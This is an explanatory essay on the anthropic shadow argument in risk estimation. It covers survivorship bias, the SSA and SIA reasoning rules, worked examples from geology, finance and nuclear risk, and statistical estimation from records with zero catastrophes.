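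Thomas argues that Jack, like Jill, cannot rule out a fatal eruption without investigation, because Jack has to learn that he is the nth person on Earth. For all he could have known beforehand, he might have lived on Mars. Jill's presence supports the comparison somewhat, since it means that somebody would exist whatever happened to Earth. Without Mars, the conclusion depends more heavily on Thomas's general principle that people should reason from the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

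### The 2010 paper's longer formula

The series-of-disasters model in the 2010 paper offers an independent check, since Ćirković and colleagues wrote it down themselves. With α as the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions and β as the chance that a disaster is lethal, the probability of k disasters and a surviving observer was:

C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k

Ćirković and colleagues start with every pair of values for α and β equally probable. Somebody who wants to know only about α has to average over β, and only the last factor contains β. The average of (1 − β)^k for β between zero and one is 1/(1 + k), which doesn't depend on α. The posterior density for the event rate is therefore:

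(N + 1) C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N−k)

This is the standard answer for a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads k times in N tosses. It peaks at k/N and averages (k + 1)/(N + 2). With one disaster on eleven occasions, the most probable rate is 1/11, or about 9%, and the average is 2/13, or about 15%. The gap between those figures comes from the short record and would be the same for a coin. Even an observer who knew β to be 0.9 would find no factor of 5.5, because (1 − β)^k would then be a constant.

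The inverted factor in the paper's printed posterior doesn't affect this, because it changes only the height of the curve and leaves the peak in the right place.

The calculation assumes that the observer's initial beliefs about α and β are independent. A geologist might instead think that frequent eruptions tend to be mild. For that geologist, surviving several eruptions is evidence that they are mild, and so that they are frequent. But a Martian geologist with the same beliefs would draw the same conclusion, so this isn't an anthropic effect either.

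### A sky that could have turned green

Toby Crisford made much the same objection in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two years before Thomas. Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes happen at random and never kill everybody. Each one has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue.

The inhabitants could make the shadow argument almost word for word. Planets that still have blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than average for their level of danger. If nine in ten catastrophes turn the sky green, blue-sky planets will have had, on average, only a tenth of the catastrophes expected from their true rate. The inhabitants live under a blue sky, so it seems they should multiply their historical count by ten.

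The inhabitants should not adjust their estimate of the danger because the sky is blue. The sky's colour depends on the danger only through the number of catastrophes, which they already know. If they correct for the bias in blue-sky records, they must also account for a blue sky being more likely on a safe planet. The two corrections cancel exactly, leaving the estimate they would have made without looking at the sky.

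So if the shadow is real, the reason must be something about existence that isn't true of the colour of the sky. One candidate is the rule that people should treat their own existence as certain under every hypothesis, since they could never have observed the alternative. To test this rule, Crisford offers a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives.

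By ordinary reasoning, the player is now 99.9% sure of holding the safer gun. Under the proposed rule, the player has learned nothing, since survival was the only thing the player could have observed. If the player has to take a second turn, someone who has learned nothing has no reason to prefer either gun and would swap for a small bribe. Measured from the start of the game, the chance of living through both turns is 49.9% for a player who plans to keep the same gun and about 0.1% for one who plans to swap, because swapping means using the dangerous gun on one of the two turns. An outside bettor would back the player who keeps the gun.

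Crisford accepts that this doesn't prove the rule false as a theory of probability. It does show that a person who acts on the rule will usually die. Crisford also suggests a planetary version, in which people know that one of two habitable planets suffers far more catastrophes than the other and must decide whether to stay on the one where they evolved. A long quiet history looks like an excellent reason to stay, and someone who discounted that history because of the shadow might move to the more dangerous planet.

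### Treating one's existence as certain

In the comments below the post, Jonas Moss defended the shadow by distinguishing two likelihoods. A bird's-eye view covers all the worlds that might have occurred, including those with green skies. A worm's-eye view covers only the worlds in which the worm is alive to look. To make the analogy fair, Moss suggested, one should suppose that worms can't live under a green sky. The worm should then use the probability of its record given that the sky is blue. In Jack's notation, this is:

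C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) q^k / (1 − p + pq)^n

The denominator is the probability of surviving. It contains p, so it doesn't cancel when the worm compares one rate with another, and dividing by it removes the evidence that Thomas wants to keep. With one eruption in eleven generations and q at 0.1, the worm's best estimate of p is one half. If every eruption is fatal, the expression equals one for every value of p below one, and the worm learns nothing about p. So the worm's-eye likelihood gives the results that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

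Moss gave an example in which it is plainly the right one to use. Somebody generates worlds at random, discarding any with a green sky, until there is one with a blue sky to show an observer. The observer was always going to see a blue sky, just as an analyst with a directory of surviving firms was always going to pick a survivor. Moss saw no important difference between this case and the analyst's own survival, because an analyst has to be alive to analyse anything.

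Crisford replied that the viewer in Moss's example was guaranteed to see some world, while a person on a single planet had no such guarantee. Crisford also raised the apparent fine-tuning of the universe. Many people treat the fact that the constants of physics permit life as evidence for many universes with different constants. That inference fails if nobody may ever find their own existence surprising. Moss wasn't sure the inference was sound, so this objection had less force than the example of the guns.

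The gun problem eventually changed Moss's mind. A player who ignores survival when judging which gun is safer, but cares about survival when deciding whether to swap, treats the same event as certain for one purpose and uncertain for the other. A worm that treats a blue sky as certain can't state the chance that the sky will turn green tomorrow. Moss concluded that the problem strongly favoured the bird's-eye view, but remained uncomfortable with the idea that one could have observed one's own non-existence. The original comment now begins with a note withdrawing its arguments.

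The one remaining way to defend the anthropic shadow argument, which Crisford also examined, requires a very large number of inhabited planets and an unusually narrow reference class. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) argues that the self-sampling assumption doesn't support the argument either.

### Deciding before the danger starts

Another way to test the shadow is to ask what a person would want their future self to believe. Consider a forecaster facing a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have "zero" on both sides. The forecaster dies if it ever lands on "one". Before each toss, the forecaster states a probability p of "one". A friend then receives 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) dollars, where x is the result, whether or not the forecaster survives. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected payment is highest when p is the true probability.

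After seven zeros in a row, a forecaster who treats survival as uninformative still thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or fixed, and states 25%. Seven zeros are certain with the fixed coin but have a probability of 1/128 with the fair one, so a forecaster writing instructions before the game would earn the friend the most with instructions to state 1/258, which is also what ordinary updating gives. Instructions to state 25% would lower the friend's expected payment on the eighth toss by about $30, even after allowing for the games that end before then.

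Death plays no special part in this calculation. Suppose that the forecaster stays conscious after a "one" but can never act again, and that the outcome is otherwise just as bad. The same instructions are still best. A shadow that depends on whether the forecaster is dead or only powerless is hard to justify as a principle of reasoning. So anyone who uses the shadow would instruct themselves not to if they could plan ahead.

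The result depends on the friend being paid even if the toss is fatal. If the payment arrived only when the forecaster lived, the best number to state would be zero for any coin. The argument also suits people who were alive before the danger began, such as a physicist waiting for a new collider to start up. Extending it to deep history takes a further assumption, because nobody existed before the Earth formed to write instructions for geologists. One has to assume that an imaginary planner at the beginning would have had the same initial beliefs as a geologist today, and a determined defender of the shadow can reject that assumption.

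Colliders provide a sharper test because the two views give very different answers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives the shadow argument in its popular form: if the Large Hadron Collider had worked, it would have destroyed the world, and nobody would be here to notice. Suppose that a collider has a one in ten chance of breaking down on each attempt to start it, and that it breaks down three times running. To people who treat their survival as certain, the breakdowns seem to favour "deadly" over "harmless" by 1,000 to one, because survivors of a deadly collider could only have seen three breakdowns, while a harmless collider would have a one in 1,000 chance of producing them.

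On the ordinary view, the breakdowns are no evidence about whether the collider is deadly. A collider that doesn't run can't hurt anyone, so the probability of three breakdowns followed by a living observer is one in 1,000 whether or not the collider is deadly. If the breakdowns went on for years, the natural conclusion would be that something, perhaps a saboteur or a faulty part, was causing them. That cause would probably keep stopping the collider, which is the opposite of what someone worried about the anthropic shadow would predict.

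### Games in which learning changes nothing

A more modest defence of the shadow is that survivors may learn something, but nothing useful. The standard illustration is a game with a six-chamber revolver and an antique vase. One to five chambers are loaded, and the player doesn't know how many. On each turn, the player spins the cylinder and fires at the vase. An empty chamber earns a reward of R, while a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. The player may stop at any time before that and keep the vase, which is worth V.

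With n loaded chambers, a player who never stops wins (6 − n)/n rewards on average. The right choice is therefore to play forever if n is below 6R/(R + V) and to stop at once otherwise. The player would like to learn n by playing, but as long as the game continues, every chamber they have tried must have been empty.

The string of empty chambers does contain information, though some people conclude that it doesn't. If the player starts out thinking that each number of bullets from one to five is equally likely, five empty chambers raise the probability of a single bullet from 20% to about 71% and lower the probability of five bullets to about 0.02%. The difficulty is that every update the player survives to make raises the expected value of playing on, from an average of 1.74 rewards at the start to 2.48 after one empty chamber and about 4.05 after five. The player does learn from surviving,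 but in this game that learning can't change the best strategy, because a player who was right to start will never see a reason to stop and one who stopped at once will see no outcomes.

Small changes to the rules make survival useful as evidence. If the vase is worth three rewards, the player should refuse to play. But if somebody forces the player to fire five times and the vase survives, playing on becomes worth more than the vase. The player should then continue, and only the five empty chambers justify that choice. Humanity's exposure to natural hazards such as supervolcanoes is closer to this version, because nobody chose it.

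Survival can also matter if the danger changes during the game. Suppose the revolver starts with one bullet, and before every shot there is an even chance that someone secretly adds another. After four shots, a player who ignored the intact vase would expect three bullets. The correct expectation is about 2.4, because the vase is less likely to have survived if several bullets were added. The player who ignores survival will sometimes give up too early.

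The vase game therefore shows that a record containing only successes can't give anyone a reason to stop. It doesn't show that the record is biased, and Jack's estimate of p isn't affected.

### Two earlier estimates, recalculated

If Thomas is right, other researchers' corrections for the shadow were unnecessary, and undoing them should change their results. Thomas works through two cases.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the natural extinction rate from the 200,000-year age of the human species. Their uncorrected likelihood for a yearly rate μ was e^(−200,000μ). To remove the supposed bias, they calculated how probable that age would be given that humans lasted long enough to become observers. In the extreme version, where observers can appear only after exactly 200,000 years, the corrected likelihood is one for every value of μ, so the age of the species provides no evidence about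 the extinction rate.

Thomas finds two things missing. That humans lasted long enough to become observers is itself evidence of a low rate, and the correction treats it as background. People also know more than the correction assumes, since they know that observers had appeared by now. The full evidence is that the species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers appeared within that time. Its probability is:

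Pr(observers by now | survival until now) × e^(−200,000μ)

If the risk of extinction doesn't affect how quickly a surviving species develops science, the term on the left doesn't depend on μ. It is then a constant and drops out, leaving the uncorrected likelihood. However slowly observers tend to appear, the highest rate that passes the one in a million standard stays at 6.9 chances in 100,000 a year rather than rising to 8.3. The highest rate that passes the one in ten standard stays at 1.2 chances in 100,000 a year rather than rising to 1.9.

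The two methods differ most on the fixed timetable. With a compulsory wait of 195,000 years, the corrected method could not rule out an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year. Thomas's method counts all 200,000 years and does rule it out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to argue that such a timetable was biologically implausible. Thomas doesn't need to, because surviving a long compulsory wait is good evidence of safety whatever made the wait compulsory. The proviso about independence still matters. If severe but survivable disasters delay the development of science, and also tend to come with a higher risk of extinction, the term on the left does depend on μ.

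Tegmark and Bostrom had estimated τ, the average time between vacuum decays, from how late the Earth formed. They too took the existence of observers as background and asked how probable a late formation date would be. Thomas again puts in all the evidence: no vacuum decay for 13.7 billion years, a planet that formed after about 9.1 billion, and observers who took roughly another 4.5 billion to evolve. If vacuum decay has no influence on the timing of the other two events, they contribute only a constant, and the likelihood is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years. Rejecting any τ that gives this a value below 5%, 1% or 0.1% yields a lower limit at each of the confidence levels that Tegmark and Bostrom used:

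| Confidence | Tegmark and Bostrom's lower limit on τ | Limit from 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | about 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | about 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | about 2.0 billion years |

Thomas's limits are a little under twice as long at every level. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on the risk from particle accelerators, one in a trillion a year, would fall by about half. It would still depend on their estimate of how much more often these collisions occur in nature than in a laboratory, which was the less certain part of the calculation.

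## When survival does bias an estimate

Thomas's cancellation applies to someone who learns from a single history, such as a geologist on the only planet available. An analyst who seeks out survivors still gets a biased estimate, and researchers have measured this bias in a few fields.

### Two facts about every sample of survivors

In both the fishing net and centenarian examples, Thomas shows what to check by separating the evidence into two facts. For Sarah, these are the size of the holes in her net and the fact that she caught only big fish. Once she takes the holes into account, the catch adds no evidence about the pond. Only the size of the holes can be evidence, as it was when somebody had designed the net for that pond. This depends on Sarah knowing the size of the holes, because if she had no idea how big they were, catching only big fish would be some evidence that the pond held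 few small ones.

David observes that his ten subjects have reached 100 and that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. The second fact follows from the first, so any evidence about the diet must again come from the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 20 on the Mediterranean diet reaches 100 if the diet is healthy, and one in 50 if it isn't. If David chose ten people at random in their youth and all ten reached 100, the result favours the healthy diet by 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,500 to one. If he went looking for ten centenarians, the fact that they reached 100 doesn't change the odds.

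He could recover some of the evidence by recording how many lives he searched. To find ten centenarians, he would need to search about 200 lives if the diet is healthy and about 500 if it isn't. An estimate from survivors therefore needs correcting when the analyst would have had survivors to study under either hypothesis and has no record of how many cases were searched to find them.

### Stock markets that closed

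Economists usually estimate the long-run return on shares from American data, and the American market is one that never closed for good. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, examined what happens to such estimates when a security has to survive to get into the sample. In their model, as NBER's *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* summarises it, the market follows a random path around a trend and disappears if it ever falls to a fixed floor. Even this simple kind of survival makes past returns look better than the returns investors should expect, and the bias grows as the floor gets higher. (NBER is the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation.)

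In a simplified version of the model, a market starts at 100 and either doubles or halves each decade with equal probability. It closes permanently if it falls to 25. Over four decades there are 16 equally likely sequences, and six of them end in closure. Of the ten survivors, five finish at 100, four at 400 and one at 1,600. These ten average 1.2 more doublings than halvings, even though the two were equally likely. If the market instead closes at 50, only six sequences survive, and they average about 1.7 more doublings than halvings.

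Brown and colleagues also found that the filter creates a false link between risk and return. Markets with bigger swings hit the floor more often, so the ones that stay above it have usually had better luck. Someone who studies only survivors will therefore overestimate how much investors were rewarded for taking risks.

In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) assembled price records going back to the 1920s for 39 markets, including ones that had failed. American shares had the highest real return from 1921 to 1996, at 4.3% a year, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Some of this gap may reflect real American advantages rather than bias. But choosing the best of 39 markets in hindsight is a much stricter selection than choosing one that survived.

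An earlier version of the study, which NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) describes, isolates the effect of survival more directly by calculating a global return from 1921 to 1995 in several ways:

| Index | Treatment of interrupted markets | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Survived | Counts each market only since its last break | 5.35% |
| Continuous | Leaves out markets that closed for good and joins up records across temporary closures | 4.86% |
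| Reconstructed | Includes failed markets and assumes that they lost half their value | 4.74% |

The difference between the first and last rows is about 0.6 percentage points a year. Compounded over 74 years, it would make a portfolio about 54% larger.

The last row depends on a guess about what investors lost when prices stopped. Markets that died had fallen by 27% on average in the year before the break, compared with 16% for markets that later recovered, but no price records the loss after trading ended. The 1997 version assumed a loss of half, and the published study assumed three quarters. In *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, Białkowski and Ronn (2014) argue for assuming a total loss. The revolutions in Russia and China wiped out shareholders completely. Białkowski and Ronn would treat Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940 the same way, even though trading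 later resumed, because wealth means little to people whose property and civil rights a regime can cancel at will. They describe their estimate as an upper bound. Because people outlived these markets, historians can still debate the losses using other records.

A survivorship correction that is right for a group's average can be wrong for one of its members. Studies of investment funds have put the survivorship bias in average returns at roughly 2 to 3%. Subtracting that figure from one surviving fund's record makes sense only if all funds, living and dead, have the same true expected return. If funds differ in skill, skilled funds are overrepresented among the survivors. An investor who has a fund's complete record, and a fair idea of how skill varied among all the funds that started, can use the record without correction, provided the fund's survival depended only on the returns in that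 record.

### A million planets

A universe with enough planets will contain survivors however dangerous those planets are, so it resembles David's search for centenarians on a larger scale.

Suppose a million planets have life. Each has the same number of people in every era until a catastrophe kills them all. The chance of a catastrophe at the end of each era is 10% on a safe planet and 90% on a dangerous one. The hazard comes from the laws of physics, so the planets are either all safe or all dangerous, and the two seem equally likely. Someone then learns that they live in their planet's second era. Ordinary updating favours safe planets by nine to one, because a safe planet has a 90% chance of reaching its second era and a dangerous one has a 10% chance.

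Philosophers have two well-known rules for cases like this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random member of some reference class of observers in the world that actually exists. SSA does not specify which reference class to use.

Suppose the class contains only people in the second era. There are 900,000 planets of such people if planets are safe and 100,000 if they are dangerous. Either way, a random member of the class is certain to live in the second era, so living there is no evidence and the odds stay even. The same holds for the third era and every later one, as long as there are enough planets for some to survive. This is the anthropic shadow, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* identifies it as the only version that works.

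Now suppose the class contains everyone who ever lives. Across all eras, the safe universe has 10 million planet-eras of people and the dangerous one about 1.1 million. People in the second era make up 9% of the total in both, so the odds are even again, this time because two pieces of evidence happen to cancel. Reaching the second era favours safety by nine to one, but the safe universe has nine times as many people in total, most of them living later, so being this early is more surprising there. Penalising a hypothesis because it predicts many later people is called the doomsday argument.

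The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds a further step, which is to favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. This multiplies the odds on the safe universe by nine, which exactly cancels the doomsday penalty.

| Observer's era | Ordinary updating | SSA, people in the same era | SSA, everyone who ever lives | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
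| Third | 81 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Fourth | 729 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 729 to 1 |

(The figures are odds in favour of safe planets.)

With the wide class, the doomsday penalty applies once and every further era of survival then counts in full, whereas with the narrow class survival never counts. Crisford therefore describes the wide-class answer as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument, and does not think any part of it should be called anthropic shadow.

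The narrow class is also hard to define outside a toy model, because it has to contain observers at the "same" point in history on planets with different histories. Crisford asks whether that means 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after speech began. Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who proposed the shadow, has argued that conclusions of this kind are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of class. Bostrom used that test against the doomsday argument, and Crisford thinks the shadow fails it too.

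It also matters that every planet in the example shares the same hazard. If half the million planets were safe and half were dangerous, the second era would contain 450,000 safe planets and 50,000 dangerous ones. The odds would then be nine to one that a random member of even the narrowest class was on a safe planet. As with the funds, the differences between cases correct the bias. A hazard that follows from physics, such as vacuum decay, could be the same everywhere. The hazard from supervolcanoes presumably varies from planet to planet, which is a problem for the shadow argument because Ćirković and colleagues thought it fitted supervolcanoes best.

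### A single world after a cold war

With only one inhabited world, SSA doesn't need a special reference class to avoid the shadow. Jessica Taylor tests the popular claim that, because the dead can't observe anything, surviving the Cold War is no evidence about nuclear danger. Her calculation assumes four equally likely kinds of world, in which nuclear risk is either high or low and a cold war either happens or doesn't. A cold war kills everyone with probability 99% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before the date of the war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

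Someone finds that they are living after a cold war. Two possibilities remain:

- High risk and survival, with a probability of 1/4 × 1%, or 0.25%.
- Low risk and survival, with a probability of 1/4 × 90%, or 22.5%.

Each of these worlds contains two billion people, half of whom live after the war. The chance of being someone who lives after the war is therefore the same in both, and it cancels out. The odds favour low risk by 90 to one, so the probability of high risk falls from 50% to about 1.1%. Limiting the class to people who live after the war gives the same result, because worlds in which everyone died have no members in that class and are excluded.

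SIA gives less weight to worlds that lose half their people, so it puts the probability of high risk at 43.6% before the observer knows anything about the date or the war. After the observer learns both, the odds are again 90 to one. SIA and SSA give the same odds here because the worlds that remain have equal populations. If low-risk worlds also had much longer futures, SSA would bring back the doomsday penalty and the two rules would give different odds.

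The supposed shadow also predicts the past poorly. Even a terrible nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to rebuild. In a world with a high nuclear risk, most observers might therefore live after at least one such war, and their archaeologists would find the ruins.

### Known chances and the number of people

SSA and SIA both have strange consequences. In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, two cosmological theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who follows SIA would be almost certain that this theory is true and would see no need for physicists to run an experiment to test it. Under SSA with a wide reference class, if the only person in existence knows that a fair coin will be tossed and that heads will lead to the creation of a million more people, that person should be nearly certain that the coin will land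 tails.

*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) starts from the principle behind the case of Jill the Martian, which is that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances, however many observers each outcome would produce. Suppose humanity has an even chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people, or late, after 100 quadrillion, and a woman learns that she is the 70 billionth person. On Thomas's view, she should still put the probability of an early end at one half.

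For people who don't know exactly who they are, Thomas derives a rule from the same principle. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

Cr(H | I am G) = ch(H) × N(G | H) / N(G)

Cr is the person's degree of belief, ch is the objective chance, and N is the expected number of positions in the world that fit the description G. If the woman knows only that she is a person, N is 10^11 given an early end and about 5 × 10^16 overall, so her belief in an early end should be one in a million. When she learns that she is the 70 billionth person, exactly one position fits in either case, and her belief returns to one half.

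Thomas admits that this initial confidence in a long future looks absurd, but accepts it as a result of the strange situation of not knowing who one is. On this view, the doomsday argument goes wrong by matching beliefs to chances in that situation instead of in the ordinary one.

The results resemble SIA's, but Thomas thinks SIA's usual justification is weak. It treats "I exist" as evidence, as though there were a fixed set of possible people and each was more likely to exist in a world with a larger population. Yet people arguably know that they exist before they look at any evidence. Thomas's rule doesn't need this assumption or a special reference class, but it does need an objective chance, which Thomas grants is a limitation. It isn't obvious that anything like a coin toss decided which laws of physics the universe would have.

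### Do survivors live in a fragile world?

Alexey Turchin accepts the anthropic shadow and concludes from it, in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), that survivors should expect to live in a world where a catastrophe is overdue and a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. Turchin calls this anthropic fragility. It requires a parameter that builds up over time, such as pressure or heat, and a tipping point beyond which disaster follows. Human activity must move the parameter in an unprecedented way, and people must be unable to learn where the tipping point is because no one survives crossing it.

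Turchin's toy example is a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core, which a few scientists have proposed might exist. Suppose such reactors explode with a half-life of 100 million years and sterilise the planet when they do. The Earth has lasted 4.5 billion years, or 45 half-lives, which has a probability of about one in 35 trillion. It would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years, because the reactor explodes at random and doesn't become more likely to explode as it ages. So the natural danger hardly matters to people alive now. The worry is that somebody might send a nuclear-powered probe to melt its way down to the core and set off an explosion.

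Ordinary updating on the Earth's age favours a harmless core over this reactor by 35 trillion to one. To get round this, Turchin argues that every Earth-like planet may share some minimum level of danger, in which case all observers would be on planets that survived by luck. Turchin compares this with the origin of life, which by one estimate happens by chance on only one planet in 10^100. Turchin also accepts that SIA limits how great the danger is likely to be. A universe with a half-life of 200 million years would have about six million times as many living planets (the paper gives 500 million times) as one with a half-life of 100 million, so an observer is much more likely to be in the safer universe.

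But that comparison considers only two universes. A third, in which planets have no reactor at all, would have about six million times as many living planets again. The argument for a minimum level of danger holds only if people have independent reason to think a harmless core is extremely improbable. Scientists may have to accept long odds for the origin of life because they know of no easier route, but a planet with nothing explosive in its core is not a strange idea.

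Turchin's main concern is the climate, where the argument is less far-fetched. Turchin cites simulations of Earth-like planets in which chance played a significant part in keeping the atmosphere habitable, and warns that greenhouse gases could trigger a "moist greenhouse" with an average temperature of about 65°C. The online discussion of *A Pin and a Balloon* includes the suggestion that, if the warming is fast enough, the tipping point might be 4°C above the mean instead of 40°C. Turchin also objects to a study that cited the Cretaceous period, when the Earth was very warm and life flourished, as grounds for reassurance, because nobody would be alive to study the period if the warmth had led to catastrophe.

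That objection goes too far, because if the Earth reached a certain temperature without tipping over, the tipping point under those conditions was higher, whether or not anyone would have survived to see it tip. The better reason for caution is that conditions have changed. The Sun is brighter than it was in the Cretaceous, and carbon dioxide may now be rising faster than it did then. A long record is better evidence about the conditions it covers than about new ones, and this applies to bridges and medicines too.

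A man who has reached 100 has shown a robust constitution, but he is more likely to die next year than a man of 40, because the risk of death rises with age. Similarly, if pressure is building up somewhere in the Earth, a long quiet period could be a bad sign. Scientists would need to find evidence of the pressure, since survival alone doesn't show whether it is building up.

### Predicting a setback from the future

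Another extension of the shadow, which Miller and Turchin call a "future anthropic shadow", applies to future events. The reasoning is that if people are bound to find themselves in histories where humanity survives, whatever makes survival possible should become more likely, and people may be able to predict it. Their example is a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. If advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, a war that destroyed the chip factories might save humanity by delaying AI.

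They begin with quantum immortality. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Believers in quantum immortality always expect to find themselves in a branch where they survive. Miller imagines a man who guesses the tenth digit of π before going to sleep. Seven quantum coins are tossed during the night, and he is killed unless his guess is right or all seven land heads.

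His guess has a one in ten chance of being right, and if it is wrong, the coins save him one time in 128. So if he wakes up in the morning, he can soundly conclude that the probability he guessed correctly is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/128), or about 93%. But if he is already sure in the evening that he will wake up, it seems he should be 93% confident then too, although he has no evidence about π and the digit is the same in every branch. Miller and Turchin find this hard to accept. They suggest that the effect might instead work through chance events such as coins and wars, but concede that "we haven't proved it yet".

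The paradox disappears if the man stops treating his survival as certain. In the evening he has about an 11% chance of waking up and a 10% chance of having guessed correctly. Waking up would be good evidence that he guessed correctly, but he doesn't have that evidence yet.

The blogger akarlin (2025) makes a more specific forecast in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*. According to akarlin, someone who thinks human-level AI is close, dangerous and hard to align should take seriously the possibility of a large but survivable disaster before the early 2030s, probably a war between the United States and China or an AI-linked biological attack. For this forecast, akarlin openly assumes that a version of SSA that samples moments of experience instead of whole lives is valid. Surviving histories contain far more of these moments, so akarlin infers that the present probably belongs to a surviving history.

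The principle has the opposite effect in a simple example. Akarlin quotes a 13% forecast for a war between the United States and China before 2035. Suppose, generously to the argument, that humanity survives AI 90% of the time after such a war and only 10% of the time without one, and that survival leads to 99 future people for every person who has lived so far. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, living this early is evidence against a long future. This makes histories that end soon more probable, and most of those have no war, so the probability of war falls from 13% to about 2%. SIA cancels this effect and leaves the probability at 13%, because the same people are alive today whichever history follows.

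Akarlin could reply that surviving civilisations may remember or simulate their past. If each person alive today had 99 simulated copies in every surviving future, and none of them could tell that they were copies, SIA would raise the probability of war to 55%. That result depends on an assumption about what distant civilisations will do with their computers, and there is no evidence for that assumption. Turchin raised a different problem in the comments, which is that a five-year delay would be far too short. The delay would have to last something like 1,000 years at the present level of civilisation for the people living during it to outnumber those who came before. Another commenter thought the whole idea was a renamed belief in divine protection.

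The forecast is right on one point about survivors, which is that their past probably includes a war. On the same figures, humanity has about a 20% chance of surviving, and 57% of the histories in which it survives include a war. A historian in a later century who knew that humanity had survived, but nothing else about the 2030s, would be right to expect a war in that decade.

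## Estimating risk from near misses and a record without catastrophes

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Thomas argues that people can treat those 80 or so safe years much like 80 tails from a coin of unknown bias, without correcting for the fact that they survived to count them. The years are good evidence that the yearly risk isn't high, but little evidence of whether it is low or very low. To tell which, researchers look at near misses and the separate steps that would lead to a disaster.

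### What 80 safe years show

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The probability of n safe years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. For 80 years, this is about one in 4,600 if p is 10%, 45% if p is 1% and 92% if p is 0.1%. So 80 safe years are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%. But they are only 1.08 times as likely if the yearly risk is one in a million as they are if it is one in a thousand.

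Statisticians often summarise such a record with an upper bound, the highest p that would still give the run a 5% chance. They solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 80 years it is about 3.7%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons with more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a disaster can't rule out a disaster rate of about 3%.

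The bound doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 3.7%, because assigning a probability to p requires a prior, a set of beliefs about p held before seeing the record. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from zero to one as equally probable, the average of p after n safe years is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/82, or about 1.2%, for 80 years.

The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight than the uniform prior on values near zero and one, and gives an estimate of 1/(2n + 2), or about 0.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results like these, and recommends building what people know into the prior.

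The same paper argues that a cautious upper bound can exaggerate risk in later calculations. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees 80 safe years should put the chance of another 80 safe years at 81/161, or about 50%. Someone who treats the 3.7% bound as the true annual risk will put it at 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the exaggeration also grows when people multiply bounds. Suppose an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has worked 80 times out of 80. The upper bound for each safeguard is three times its average estimate, so the product of the bounds is nine times the product of the averages.

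### Adding near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe and did not. To use near misses, an analyst can return to the series-of-disasters model, with α as the chance of a dangerous event in a given year and β as the chance that such an event becomes a catastrophe. The yearly risk is α × β. If the analyst starts with independent uniform priors, N years with k dangerous events and no catastrophe again give α an average of (k + 1)/(N + 2). The lethality β has had k chances to show itself and never has, so the zero-failure formula gives 1/(k + 2). The two remain independent given this record, so the estimated risk is the product of their averages:

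risk per year = (k + 1)/(N + 2) × 1/(k + 2)

For a record of 80 years, this gives:

| Near misses | Estimated event rate | Estimated lethality | Estimated yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 50% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Each near miss is evidence both that dangerous events are common and that they are survivable. With these priors, the first effect is slightly stronger, so near misses raise the estimated risk, but most of the increase comes from the first few. The estimate never exceeds 1/(N + 2), or 1.2%, which is also what someone who ignores near misses would estimate.

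The lower figure in the top row depends heavily on the choice of priors. A uniform prior on the risk itself has an average of one half, while the product of two uniform quantities has an average of one quarter. If the analyst adds a third step that nobody has ever observed, and gives it a uniform prior too, the estimate for a record without near misses halves again to 0.3%, although nothing about the world has changed. A model with many unobserved steps can therefore give a reassuringly low estimate simply because it has many steps.

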